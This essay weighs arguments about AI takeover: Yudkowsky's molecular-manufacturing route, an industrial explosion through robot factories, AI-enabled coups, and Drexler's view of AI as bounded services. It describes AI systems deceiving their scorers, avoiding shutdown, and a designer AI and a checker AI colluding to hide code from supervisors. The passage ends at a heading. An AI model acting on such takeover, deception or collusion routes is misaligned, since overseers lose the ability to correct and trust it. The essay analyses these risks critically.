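Yudkowsky called it a failure of imagination to feel safe, as many people do, because a fast-thinking AI would still have to act through slow physical equipment. He asked readers to picture a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. Molecular machines are an obvious candidate because Drexler had calculated that molecular manipulators could complete more than a million operations a second. Such machines could also copy themselves, using atoms as a ready supply of precise parts.

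Yudkowsky's chapter describes one way an AI could build its own means of power. The AI learns to design proteins that do a particular job, has commercial laboratories make them, and gets someone to put them together through payment or deception. The result is a crude molecular machine that builds a better one, and so on up to molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week, which would give an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human the equivalent of some 19,500 years to think. He acknowledged that he had made up the scenario and did not know what the shortest path would be.

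The week begins when the AI can solve the protein-folding problem. Critics used to ask how anyone could know that even a superhuman AI would do this, and Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's essay that he has heard the question less often since AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. That is a fair point against those critics, but predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing proteins that work together as a programmable machine, and laboratories have had little success with such machines.

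### Whether molecular manufacturing is a premise or an illustration

Yudkowsky says he uses nanotechnology as his example because detailed analysis has given physically attainable "lower bounds" on what it could do. He means a superhuman mind could do at least this much, and probably find something better that no human has thought of. On this reading, a chemist could refute the example without refuting the argument, because the AI would use another method.

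His own list of dangerous systems partly supports his view. MIRI's essay describes several kinds of AI that people would have to get right on the first attempt. Some build molecular systems, either with permission or by paying a human to assemble the ingredients. But the list also includes two kinds that don't need an assembler. One builds something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked, and the other can manipulate people as if they were machinery.

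Still, "lower bound" is too strong a term, because molecular manufacturing sets no lower bound if it turns out to be unworkable. The argument might hold even then, since its conclusion isn't specifically about molecular manufacturing. But its defenders should then be at least somewhat less confident, because they chose that technology as an especially clear example.

Other routes exist in theory. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several dozen scenarios, and Bostrom (2009) listed molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as separate threats. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* begins with an AI that advises its host company on how to allocate resources. The staff do not really understand the system, and it convinces them to keep its existence secret so that they stay ahead of their competitors. At this stage the AI can influence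 people who have machinery but has none of its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares also chose a different route for their longest story, which takes up one of the three parts of their 2025 book and follows a fictional AI called Sable. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note on a video version of the story, the book's plot includes a global pandemic in several waves. Biotechnology already exists, so the pandemic does not depend on whether Drexler was right.

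But an AI that could harm people could not necessarily replace them. A pandemic would also kill people who run the power stations and make the computer chips that the AI needs. It could pay or persuade others to do the work, but it would then still depend on people. Robots could eventually take over, but they would need mines, factories and a steady supply of chips, and building all of that would probably take years and be hard to hide. One answer is that the AI could rebuild from very little, perhaps a few surviving computers, some solar panels and a robot able to make more robots. That equipment would need almost complete closure, meaning the ability to make nearly all of its own parts, and no existing robot comes close to it.

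Molecular manufacturing is the only one of these routes that might provide copying, independence and speed together. The AI could find someone to make things for it without any molecular machines, and ordinary robots could in principle give it an industry that copies itself and needs no people. But doing all this within days and without warning would probably require molecular manufacturing or something equally fast and compact. Yudkowsky claims it could happen that suddenly when he writes that losing to such an AI might look like everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. Someone who doubts that assemblers will ever work can reasonably reject the sudden scenario and still worry about a slow one.

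The arms race Gubrud describes would make the slow version more likely. If governments afraid of falling behind built an independent industry for an AI, it would not have to build one in secret and would only need to stop obeying.

Molecular manufacturing could also contribute to a takeover by making computers too powerful. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Yudkowsky imagines a well-meaning international consortium that develops the technology, prevents replicator accidents and defends the world against hostile replicators. Very powerful tiny computers still become widely available, and somebody uses them to create an AI by brute force, without understanding it well enough to make it safe. Progress on ordinary chips has made this possibility less important too.

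### The chain of unproven steps

A story with six uncertain steps is less probable than any one of them. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the whole story would have a 26 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have less than a 2 per cent chance. Yudkowsky's own chapter warns of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable as it gains details, although every added detail makes it less likely.

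His defence is that the AI can choose another path whenever one is blocked. Suppose it has n independent routes to physical power and each works with probability p. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an AI had ten independent routes to power, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65 per cent. Showing that a particular route is unlikely to work therefore does not show that the AI would fail.

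The formula assumes that the routes fail independently, which they probably wouldn't. Biotechnology, robotics and molecular manufacturing may all need long series of experiments, so a single obstacle could hold up all three. Every route also depends on the premises about superhuman ability and differing aims, and adding routes doesn't make those premises more likely. If the chance that both are true is 20 per cent, the chance that the whole argument holds is at most 20 per cent, however many routes there are.

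How much weight to give to routes that nobody has thought of depends largely on what one compares the AI with. In his chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that a hostile AI resembling a human genius would be a fairly mild threat, while one resembling a civilisation a century or a millennium ahead of ours might quickly invent molecular manufacturing. An AI that differed from us as we differ from wolves would use methods that we couldn't understand, much as a wolf cannot understand a gun. Yudkowsky considered this last comparison the closest, though he admitted that it doesn't lend itself to detailed stories.

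The view is also hard to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that the 2025 book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and the Sable story instead of evidence. Kraus (2025) likewise treated the book's case as open in a review for *Lawfare*, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The book's bluntness was deliberate. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might be ready to act if someone made the case plainly.

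A story like Sable's can show that a sequence of events is coherent. AI in Context adds that Sable has several abilities that the most powerful models lacked at the time but might plausibly gain within a few years. This helps to answer the objection that the story is fantasy, but it does little to show how probable the sequence is.

### Where the differing aims come from

Much of this would be good for people if the AI wanted what they want. Yudkowsky uses the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. An AI able to bake a city-sized cheesecake would not necessarily want to bake one. He therefore needs a separate argument that the AI's aims would differ from ours, and MIRI's essay gives far more space to that argument than to nanotechnology.

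Much of the argument concerns training. Developers score an AI's behaviour and adjust the system until the scores improve. Many different aims could produce the same high-scoring behaviour, and nobody yet has a general way to look inside the system and check which aims it has. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors strictly for passing on their genes. Humans nevertheless ended up with other aims, and once they were clever enough they invented contraception. The people who do the scoring also make mistakes, and an AI that had learned to seek high scores could get them by deceiving those people or taking control of the scoring.

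He adds that AIs with very different aims would behave in similar ways while pursuing them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid correction. For example, a machine that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone has switched it off. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself.

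Yudkowsky argues that developers can't rely on testing an AI and fixing whatever is wrong, because the most important test is too dangerous to run. They can safely observe a system only while it is too weak to defeat them. An AI that behaves well at that stage may do so because it has no better option. Its behaviour could change once it is strong enough to defeat the developers, and they would then have no second chance to fix it.

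The evolution example is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it sound. It is a single case, as he concedes when he calls it "our one data point". Developers, unlike evolution, also know what they want, can test a system at many stages and can change the training when they dislike what they find. An AI with imperfect aims might still care about people enough to leave them alive. Yudkowsky writes that people could probably build a safe superhuman AI in six months if they had a textbook of working methods from a hundred years in the future, but he claims they are not on course to find those methods in time. This is a forecast about how well engineers will do under pressure, and it is much less certain than the title of the 2025 book implies.

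Several times in 2026, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. This is a reason to take the problem of control seriously, but it is not evidence about physical production.

### Whether several AIs would check one another

If one AI might turn against people, perhaps other AIs could watch it. Companies and governments already build competing systems, and an AI with different aims would have reason to expose a rival.

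Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent AIs would make a deal that excludes people. MIRI's essay gives the example of one AI that designs molecular machines and another that checks the designs. The two AIs have different goals, neither of which includes human welfare. The designer hides code in its plans for a new AI that will divide everything between the two. The checker recognises the offer and approves the plans, while the human supervisors see nothing wrong.

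The example assumes that each AI can be sure the other will keep the bargain. Yudkowsky suggests that they could do this by reasoning about each other's code. Yet in the same essay he stresses that nobody knows what goes on inside the tables of numbers that make up a modern AI. A superhuman AI might read them much better than its makers can, but it would have to read them well enough to risk its future on the result. The checker could also benefit from reporting the designer, especially while people still control the electricity and can reward it.

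The 2008 chapter gives a different reply, that there may never be several comparable AIs. If ability jumps suddenly, the first system to pass the threshold could be far ahead before a second one reaches it. Yudkowsky cites humans as a precedent, because they were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. If AIs instead improve gradually, rivals will probably exist, and the argument works only if they collude.

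In the arms race, rival states would build their AIs to defeat each other and would try hard to keep them from communicating, which should make collusion more difficult. But the states would also give those AIs weapons and factories, so any deal between the AIs would be much more dangerous than one between two office programs.

### How long the AI would need human hands

Even a hostile AI with no rivals would at first depend on people to run experiments and to build and repair equipment. Yudkowsky's estimate of a week assumes that superhuman design could replace nearly all of the trial and error that new technology has always needed. If it couldn't, the AI might think for seconds and then wait years for results, giving people time to notice that something was wrong.

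The best reply is that a long delay protects people only if someone is suspicious enough to investigate, and they might have no reason to be. An AI that wanted factories would not have to bribe anyone if its designs made money, since companies would compete to build them. It could behave well throughout, as in Bostrom's covert phase, while people became more dependent on it every year.

Waiting would be risky for the AI as well. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading developer has an AI able to destroy the world, five others will have the same capability. An AI that needed ten years of human help would face rivals for most of that time, and its own developer might replace it with a newer model. It might feel forced to act before it was ready, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. Yudkowsky uses this prediction to argue that people cannot just refrain from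 building dangerous AI, but the competition he predicts would also make a slow, secret takeover harder.

The disagreement is largely about how long an AI would take to build its own means of power, which researchers could at least try to estimate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing a precisely defined technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they can use, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. For the takeover argument, the technology would be an industry that can keep the AI's computers running without people. If building it took a week, no government could respond in time, but if it took twenty years, the AI would have to hide its aims through several changes of government, many inspections and repeated attempts by its makers to replace it.

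## The view that automated industry is dangerous without nanotechnology

An AI could do without people only if mines, power stations and chip factories could run without them. Companies and governments might openly build such facilities anyway, because they would be profitable. Some writers think this industry would be dangerous even if every machine in it obeyed its owner. They mean ordinary machines made of steel, copper and silicon, and treat molecular manufacturing as something that might come later.

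In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, describe how robot factories could build more and better robot factories. They expect this "industrial explosion" to follow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. Office work leaves documents and recordings that an AI can learn from, while data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. A company that trains a powerful AI can also run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after perfecting the design. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough note and ask readers to criticise it.

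### From managed workers to factories that build factories

The process would begin with people taking instructions from AI. Manual workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch them, correct them as they worked and use the data to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best would double it, running all firms about as well as the top ones would triple it, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round down to ten.

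That figure is probably too high. The factors overlap, since some firms do well because they employ the best workers. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials to produce twice as much, and good advice doesn't provide those. But even a doubling would be a large change, and it could come early because it needs no new robots. Many people would still do manual work at this stage, including some who had lost office jobs, while AI took over running the factories.

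Robots would then take over the manual work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every job that people do remotely could also operate machinery. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, but these machines lacked a mind to guide them through unfamiliar tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect better AI to solve the problem of controlling robots, and mass production to make robots cheaper, as it did for solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

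Davidson and Hadshar picture a large group of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, until the group as a whole can produce a second group. No single robot would have to copy itself. Many early robots would have human shapes, because people designed today's equipment for human bodies, but later factories could use whatever shapes worked best.

How fast this happened would depend on how much output was reinvested. Today an extra machine is of little use without a worker to run it. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, according to Binder, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could staff new factories, owners would have reason to put much more of their output into expansion. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working round the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This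 calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and computing, and assumes the robot is as good as the worker at every hour. But a robot that took two years to pay for itself would still be an excellent investment.

Growth might look unremarkable at first. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. Investors would bid against each other for equipment and builders, the prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might hire more people while the boom lasted. A government waiting for mass unemployment as its warning sign could miss the start of the boom.

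Molecular manufacturing comes last in this sequence. Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones; bacteria are an example. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect engineers to make ever smaller machines once factories of ordinary size can't produce any faster. If molecular manufacturing is impossible, growth would stop speeding up sooner, but the earlier steps could still happen.

### What the growth models assume

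All of this depends on turning labour into something that an economy can manufacture. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, give a very simple version:

Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, B is what one worker produces in a year, and A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. In today's economy, production requires both machines and workers, so adding machines alone soon achieves little. In this equation, machines add to output without workers. If owners reinvest enough of the output, it grows exponentially even if A never rises. If A also rises, growth gets faster, and the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. In both cases, labour's share of income falls towards zero. The effect of automating research without automating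 production is much less certain, which is a reason to worry about automated factories as well as clever software.

Hanson's model, in which growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, makes a more cautious assumption about returns. His weights for labour, ordinary capital and computers add up to 0.77, so doubling all three raises output by only about 71%. Growth still speeds up because machine labour keeps getting cheaper. He also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, but its results were extremely sensitive to labour's weight. Lowering that weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without limit. A model this sensitive to small changes is a poor forecasting tool, and Hanson sensibly based his conclusions on the version without this learning effect.

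Binder is a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He models the economy using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, rather than broad categories such as "labour" and "capital". He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, and calculates that the whole system, expanding as fast as it could, would double its output roughly every year. He assumes no new technology and no AI cleverer than people, so his estimate should interest readers who doubt claims about superintelligence.

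| | Labour | Capital | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Machines compete with people for the same jobs once they are cheap enough | New capital works at once and never wears out | Diminishing, with technology improving at a fixed rate |
| Davidson and Hadshar | AI directs people, then robots replace them | Robots and factories make more of both, but factories take time to build | Costs fall with experience, so growth speeds up |
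| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI and robots replace almost all skilled labour | In their example, three-quarters of automated factories make more factories | A larger industry makes AI and robots more efficient, so growth speeds up |
| Binder | Robots and chips replace all industrial workers | US production methods of 2017; the fastest case reinvests almost everything | Constant: twice the inputs give twice the output |

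People drop out of production almost entirely in every row, and most of the extra growth comes from this. If they kept a few essential tasks, those tasks could limit total production. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the workers can do the remaining task, and a laid-off lorry driver can't easily take over repairing chip-making equipment.

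Another reason for doubt is historical. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, pointed out that earlier transformative technologies arrived without explosive growth. But electricity and computers still needed people to use them, so they are a better guide to partial automation than to full automation. Vasco Grilo made a criticism that is harder to answer when he shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder about his work, on a forum. He thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

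### Gubrud's forecast for wages and trade

Gubrud expected an economic upheaval as well as an arms race. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he forecast that wage labour, multinational capitalism and global markets would "evaporate as the organizing principles of the world system". Countries would make what they needed from local materials, so trade in raw materials and finished goods would shrink. City dwellers would have no work and little hope of finding any, while the people who already had land and wealth would keep them.

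Gubrud feared that demagogues would exploit this in democracies, and that dictators or rich industrialists elsewhere might deport or kill people they considered surplus. Poor countries would lose the income they earn from cheap labour and raw materials and would depend on whichever power supplied their technology. Trade would no longer give the great powers a common interest in peace, while new machinery would make the oceans, Antarctica and space worth fighting over. He allowed that all might turn out well, but said that nobody knows how to organise a golden age.

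His forecast about trade depends heavily on molecular manufacturing, which could in principle build most things from common elements such as carbon. Ordinary robots need copper, iron and chips, and few countries have all of these. With AI but no molecular manufacturing, trade in raw materials might well grow, and countries with good mines could do better. Countries that mainly export cheap labour would have no such protection.

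The forecast about wages holds up better, though economists don't agree on it. In Hanson's model, computers raise wages as long as they do few jobs, because doing one job well makes the others more valuable. Once machines can do any job, wages fall along with the cost of the machines. With his figures, wages would halve every two years and might drop below what a person needs to live on. People could still get richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, so whether they do depends largely on who owns the machines. Wages could rise if the owners specially valued services that only people can provide.

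Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants, who raise the total pay of local workers if they bring different skills, even though workers in some occupations lose. But wages can fall if investors put their money into robots and leave human workers with less equipment. A firmer finding, and one that matters more for power, is that nearly all income would go to the owners of capital and natural resources whatever happens to wages.

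An automated economy could grow very fast while making little that ordinary people would ever buy, though a lack of customers might stall it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a case in which most people have no money to spend, the rich already have all they want, and firms therefore cut production and investment. It also cites a model in which falling wages reduce savings until the capital stock shrinks. Both could happen in consumer industries. But Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live off capital currently save more of their income than people who live off wages, and a government that wants more weapons than its rival may always want more.

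### Rulers who no longer need their people

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and fight, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who get their revenue from oil can already ignore their citizens, and often do. An automated economy could put every government in that position, because it would supply both the revenue and the army. Gubrud had worried that leaders could start wars without anyone refusing to fight, while Binder worries that citizens would lose leverage over their own governments even in peacetime.

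Norway also shows that this isn't inevitable. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive unearned wealth if they are established first. But full automation would replace workers, soldiers and civil servants, which Norway's oil did not do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that dictators now rely on supporters to administer the state and put down revolts, and that those supporters can change sides. Drones, robots and automated officials that obeyed one person would remove this check. The ruler could also save a copy of a loyal AI and keep replacing its workers with fresh copies, so that the workforce's loyalty would never fade.

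Seizing power might become easier as well. A coup has usually required many people to go along with it. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden worried about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that insiders could plant instructions in military AI, a foreign enemy could hack it, and an elected leader could use it to stay in office. A company with the most advanced technology might even quickly build an automated army from scratch.

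The company scenario is the hardest to believe, at least early on. An army needs space, materials and power, and a government that still had its own soldiers would probably notice the factories. The scenario becomes more plausible if the government already depends on the same company for its weapons.

Unlike the danger that worries Yudkowsky, this one gets worse as developers get better at making AI do what they tell it. They could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, which would help. But somebody would have to decide which orders were illegal, and whoever controlled the training could make the AI stop refusing.

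### Early leads and slow institutions

A lead in automated industry might grow by itself. If two countries expand at the same constant rate, the one that starts earlier keeps the same proportional advantage, as in an arms build-up, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the advantage widens if growth speeds up. In their example, an economy's output at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead on the same path. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. These numbers are only an illustration, and followers can often copy what a leader has learnt. Yet even ordinary differences in growth add up. If the US economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have been roughly the size of Germany's by the end.

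Authoritarian countries might do well in such a contest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they could reinvest more of their output and might be more willing to ignore environmental rules. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether such countries could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race for industrial dominance. But the Soviet Union reinvested a large share of its output for decades and still fell behind, partly because its planners wasted so much. AI planners might avoid this waste.

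Leaders could also take things that latecomers will need. They might buy up scarce minerals, put solar farms on the high seas or file huge numbers of patents before others saw the value.

Governments would have to respond to all this at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technological progress compressed into ten years, with political events speeding up to match. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. Peacetime institutions also have fixed timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had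 to give at least 15 days' public notice.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, list reasons why regulation already lags behind technology. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, pay higher salaries and lobby to keep arrangements that suit them. Governments find it hard to predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time the effects are obvious, changing course is expensive. Rapid industrial growth would make these problems worse and would also put cautious countries at a greater disadvantage. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels to protect the climate would take closer to two years than one to double its output, so a country that took this precaution would fall steadily behind any that did not.

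### Whether firms would adopt it slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole picture in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. An invention has little economic effect until people turn it into useful products and organisations rearrange their work around them. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines decades later. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to be slow to trust AI where mistakes are costly, because good test results don't prove that a system is reliable in practice.

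The evidence from 2026 differs between software and physical work. Binder reports that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. This counts against the view that every stage will take decades. But people can adopt a tool without producing more with it. Binder's attempts to automate his own job failed, and he compares watching an AI run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

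Physical automation has much further to go. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, and that the world's stock of robots of all kinds had taken six years to double. A child-sized humanoid now costs about $13,500, so price alone probably doesn't explain why so few firms use humanoids. They still aren't good enough at most jobs. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, but they describe robots without human-level AI, and the industrial argument is about what happens once such AI exists.

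New firms, however, would not have to wait for old ones to change. Binder thinks the spread of AI workers would look more like the arrival of skilled labourers than the spread of cars or trains. A start-up could use AI in every job from its first day and undercut competitors that were still retraining their staff. Electrification partly supports this reply, since owners who built new factories could plan them around electric motors, while owners of old ones had to work with their existing buildings.

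The reply works better for software companies than for manufacturers. A fully automated manufacturer would still need land, permits, a grid connection and suppliers, and many of those suppliers would be established firms with human staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that new power stations and advanced factories take about one to three years to build, even without permit delays. They add that a country willing to waive the permits could soon have most of the world's industry. Binder likewise expects that if one country refuses the robots, another will accept them and collect the profits. Both arguments assume that the willing country could get the chips and the AI, which a small number of companies and governments now control.

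Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but much less so if the question is how dangerous it would be. Ten years of slow adoption would give people time to settle who owns the machines and who commands the armed ones, while governments still needed people's work and taxes.

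## The view that greater productive capacity can lower the danger

Drexler thinks people could use a sudden increase in productive power to make themselves safer. He sets out this view in *AI Prospects*, a series of essays whose *About the Author* page lists him as a senior research fellow at RAND Europe working on the geopolitics of AI. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* brings together 27 of the essays. He asks what people would have to do to make things go well, without giving odds that they will.

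Drexler's main focus has shifted from the assembler to AI since *Engines of Creation* was published in 1986. That book warned that replicators might escape, and that a government with assemblers and AI could arm itself very quickly and might no longer need its citizens. Drexler already hoped then that defensive machines, which he called active shields, would protect people.

### AI as a service

Drexler describes intelligence as a resource that people can apply to tasks. He thinks people imagine a superhuman AI as a creature because every intelligence they have known evolved, and animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Drexler (2025) points out in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that AI training instead rewards a model for doing tasks well, and the model's own survival is not among the goals. He compares this to breeding dogs and cattle, which made them more useful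 to people and less able to live in the wild. He calls the usual result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

A Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, illustrated the idea with a superhuman Google Translate, which might handle hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns but would still be a translation app. Drexler doesn't expect AI to stay that narrow, though. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk about futures that nearly everyone would prefer, Drexler (2018) described a growing collection of AI services. Because one of the services would develop new ones, the collection could eventually do anything that a single general AI could do.

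For large projects, Drexler would copy the way people already organise them. Several competing models would draft plans, and others would look for faults. People would choose a plan with AI advice, and specialised systems would carry out the parts, each with a fixed budget and limited authority. Other systems would check the results so that people could revise the plan. Nobody understands every part of a spacecraft, yet institutions organised this way have sent people to the Moon. Drexler accepts Yudkowsky's argument that an AI pursuing an open-ended goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid correction. He denies that a highly capable AI must have such a goal, since a system that must finish one job on time and within budget has little use for unlimited power.

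He also answers Yudkowsky's story in which an AI that designs and an AI that checks its work make a secret bargain. Developers could train the two differently, restrict their communication and reward the checker for finding faults, which would make a bargain much harder. But if only a few companies make the most capable models, and use similar methods, a checker may share the blind spots of the system it is checking.

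The market may not follow Drexler's design, since companies now sell AI agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. Drexler replies that these products mostly organise work on a task and have no lasting aims of their own. He concedes that self-preserving behaviour can arise from some kinds of training, from imitating the people in the training data, from design choices, or from economic pressure on "AI/corporate entities (beware!)". He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular conditions that people could change. This distinction is useful to engineers, but the danger remains if avoiding it would cost developers money. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x risk* also notes that there may be pressures towards agents even if advanced AI doesn't require them.

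*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* raises a deeper objection, arguing that skill at long tasks and "wanting" tend to come together. A system that keeps finding its way around obstacles to a distant result behaves as if it wanted that result. One critic replied that he could plan the destruction of the world without wanting to do it. The answer was that this shows someone can plan a thing without wanting it, but not that someone can plan it without wanting anything at all.

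Drexler's structure partly avoids this problem by dividing long projects into short tasks, with human decisions in between. But those decisions take time, and a company or army that removed them might beat one that kept them. Drexler says he has yet to describe in detail how such organisations would work at different scales or cope with particular failures. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to the essays, says he writes little about the cases in which people would want agents anyway.

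He also thinks obedient AI could do harm. He worries that developers will get very good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media companies did when they tuned their feeds for engagement and produced addiction and polarisation. A dictator could also direct a set of well-behaved AI services.

### Why he puts AI before assemblers

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." He thinks AI has reopened the route to molecular manufacturing through protein design, although several further generations of materials and devices would have to follow. But he tells readers that they can largely set molecular manufacturing aside for his present argument.

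His reason is that ordinary technology would have broadly similar effects. The essays are about what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems on a large scale. AI could speed up every one of these stages without an assembler. For example, more people would buy better robots, and the extra sales would lower the cost of robots and supply more data for improving them. Assemblers would add to this capacity, but design would be the bottleneck for them too, and its speed would depend on AI. Some people who expect AI to act much more independently also put AI before assemblers. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop things like molecular manufacturing within a year or two.

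Putting AI first makes Drexler's case much stronger, because it no longer depends on assemblers being possible. But "broadly similar" obscures a large difference in speed. A thousandfold expansion might take an afternoon with the fastest machinery Gubrud imagined, but ten years if ordinary machinery doubled annually. Governments could plausibly negotiate and correct mistakes over ten years, but not in an afternoon, so Drexler's hopes for cooperation may fit the ordinary technology better.

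### What abundance does to the odds

In his 2018 talk, Drexler asked what happens to rivalry when there is suddenly far more to share. Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's resources, and each power's benefit grows with the logarithm of its holdings, so every doubling is worth the same. If total resources grow by a factor of g and each power keeps half, each gains ln g. If one power instead takes 90 per cent of the total, it gains ln(1.8g).

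Taking that much means risking a conflict. Suppose that a failed attempt destroys the expansion and leaves both powers where they started. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than

p = ln g / ln(1.8g)

Drexler compared 50 per cent growth with thousandfold growth. The other rows and the chances in the last column follow from the same assumptions.

| Growth in total resources | Gain from keeping half | Gain from taking 90% | What the loser holds, compared with the start | Chance of success needed |
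|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.3 times as much | 41% |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 1.28 | 0.4 times as much | 54% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | twice as much | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 200 times as much | 92% |

With growth of 50 per cent, a power that takes nearly everything more than doubles its gain and leaves its rival poorer than before. After a thousandfold expansion, taking nearly everything adds less than a tenth to its gain, and even the loser is enormously richer. A cautious government should settle for a reasonable share, because fighting for more would risk nearly all of its gain for a small addition.

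The calculation also shows that the argument depends on a failed attempt damaging the expansion. The difference between the two gains is 0.59 in every row, so abundance doesn't make a bigger share less valuable in absolute terms. It only increases what a reckless power could lose. If a failed attempt left the expansion intact and gave the loser 10 per cent of it, the attempt would need a 73 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, however much resources grew. Drexler's argument therefore works better against open war, which would probably wreck the factories, than against a seizure so quick or quiet that the growth continues.

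Leaders would also have to look far enough ahead. Drexler specifies a single large expansion, not a series of small steps. A government that considered one doubling at a time would be in the second row each time, where a 54 per cent chance is good enough. History gives little guidance, because no government has planned for a thousandfold increase within its own term.

Many conflicts aren't about resources. On status, Drexler suggests that growth could leave everyone's rank unchanged. The billionaires would "remain on top, and build starships", while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft, an example he says he means seriously. He also expects that fighting over the resources of the South China Sea would come to look absurd. That may be true of the fish and the oil, but a government that regards an island as part of its nation won't accept a thousand times as much steel instead.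 Keeping everyone's rank unchanged also satisfies those already at the top more than a rising power that expects to overtake them.

Military strength is also relative, so a nine-to-one advantage in factories is just as dangerous after productive capacity expands as before. Drexler acknowledges this when he writes that radical abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

### Defences that a rival could check

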